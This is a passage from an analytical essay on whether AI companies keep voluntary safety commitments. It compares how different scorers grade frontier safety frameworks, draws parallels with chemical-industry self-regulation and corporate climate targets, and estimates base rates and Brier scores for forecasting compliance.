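The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. These companies have different owners, leaders and internal disputes, so a shared pressure such as competition explains this better than four separate factional defeats. The companies may also have copied one another.

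### Three ways to grade the Seoul promise

Researchers have graded the promise to publish a safety framework in at least three ways, with very different results. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts only whether a framework exists, and by that measure ten of the sixteen original signers had kept the promise by December 2025. The Midas Project asked whether each company had met every part of the commitment, and concluded in February 2025 that most had not. The companies it listed as falling short included Meta, which had published a framework, and Mistral, which still had none in mid-2026.

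*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the contents of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, so each company could raise its score substantially by adopting commitments that competitors have already made.

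Scores on these criteria measure how much a company has promised, because the researchers gave less credit for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm commitments. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a company broke its word. A vague framework scores badly even though it is easier to comply with.

Rankings also differ between assessments. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, because Meta's written commitments are more explicit. They note that AI Lab Watch, a site that also looked at research and model cards, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. G42 came third in Stelling and colleagues' ranking, with 24%, but SaferAI, the organisation behind that study, had helped G42 write its framework.

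All of these scorers place Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because some of them share sources. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's records for its section on research.

### What the scorers can't see

All these scores depend on what companies publish. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero whether it did nothing or did the work without describing it publicly. This matters most for the security of model weights, where publishing the details could help a thief, so the low score may partly reflect sensible secrecy.

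An index can also rank a company highly while one of its safeguards is missing. Anthropic came first in the July 2025 index while its filters were off on its contractors' platforms, and again in July 2026, a month before it disclosed the problem. No outsider could have found the missing filters by reading Anthropic's policies, whereas anyone can see that a safety report is late, as happened at Google and xAI.

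Large companies may also score higher because they have more staff to document what they do. Part of the gap between the Forum's members and the other companies could therefore come from differences in documentation.

This may start to change. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors with enough access could check what companies do, but forecasters will benefit only if the findings become public.

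### How voluntary promises fare in other industries

The American chemical industry began a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after the deadly gas leak at Bhopal, India. Its supporters expected membership to make good environmental practice normal. Critics expected companies to join for the reputation and do little, because the programme had no explicit penalties.

King and Lenox tested these predictions in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, and their results favoured the critics. They concluded that even strong pressure on companies to behave like their peers can fail to stop opportunism, and that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that the harm from failed self-regulation often falls on the whole industry, so each company is tempted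 to leave the effort to the others.

King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective self-regulation programmes are backed by campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. The White House commitments had no formal checks or penalties, though companies did face the threat of regulation.

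Corporate climate targets offer better numbers. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, looked at 1,041 companies with emissions targets that expired in 2020:

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8% |
| Never reported the outcome | 320 | 31% |

The Finnish airline Finnair belongs to the last group. By 2020, its target for that year had disappeared from its financial statements, and it had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

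Some of the companies that went silent had replaced their targets with more ambitious ones, but many were hiding a failure. The researchers could work out some of these companies' results from other data, and 63% of those companies would have missed their target. If that share holds for all 320 silent companies, about 202 failed, and the true failure rate was about 28%.

Cost seems to matter here too. In industries with high emissions, where cuts are usually harder, 56% of companies met their targets, compared with 70% in other industries. Jiang and colleagues detected no significant reaction from investors, the media or environmental rating agencies when companies missed their targets, although announcing a target had improved media coverage and environmental ratings.

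In countries that required environmental disclosure, 57% of companies met their targets, compared with 71% elsewhere. The difference came mainly from targets that disappeared. One possible reason is that companies prefer dropping a target to openly missing it when more people are watching. Another is that reports of success are less reliable where disclosure isn't required. The first explanation is another reason to expect more revisions from AI companies under laws such as SB 53.

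News coverage of these targets was unusually favorable. Journalists covered 48 of the companies that succeeded, three that failed and none that went silent, so a reader would have seen a success rate of 94%. Coverage of AI companies probably makes their record look worse than it is.

### Forecasting without inside knowledge

A forecaster who knows nothing about a company's factions can start from these rates. Companies passed 53% of the White House checks, 63% of the original Seoul signers had published a framework by December 2025, and 61% of companies met their climate targets. The figures measure different things, and their similarity may be a coincidence, but 60% is a reasonable first guess for a moderately demanding promise. That guess alone helps little, because if companies keep 60% of such promises, a forecaster who always says 60% will get an average Brier score of 0.24, barely better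 than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

The White House scores show what more information would add. Suppose a forecaster has to predict each of the 480 results, knowing only some of the others:

| What the forecaster uses | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The overall pass rate | 0.25 |
| How the company did on its other checks | 0.23 |
| How other companies did on the same check | 0.18 |
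| Both | 0.15 |

Knowing which promise is being checked helps predict compliance more than knowing which company made it. Without the watermarking checks, the error from using the promise rises from 0.18 to just under 0.20, which is still lower than the error from using the company's record. The company mattered more in the earlier comparison without watermarking because that comparison used averages for whole commitments, which hide differences like the one between reporting abilities and reporting safety evaluations.

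These forecasts use no information about factions. Adding it might reduce the remaining error, but so might adding information about costs or release checklists, and part of the error comes from the scoring.

For a pledge to stop developing a model, 60% is probably far too high, since four leading companies weakened or dropped theirs before they had to act on them. In the climate data, targets disappeared more than three times as often as companies admitted missing them, so a forecaster should first ask whether the promise will still exist when it falls due.
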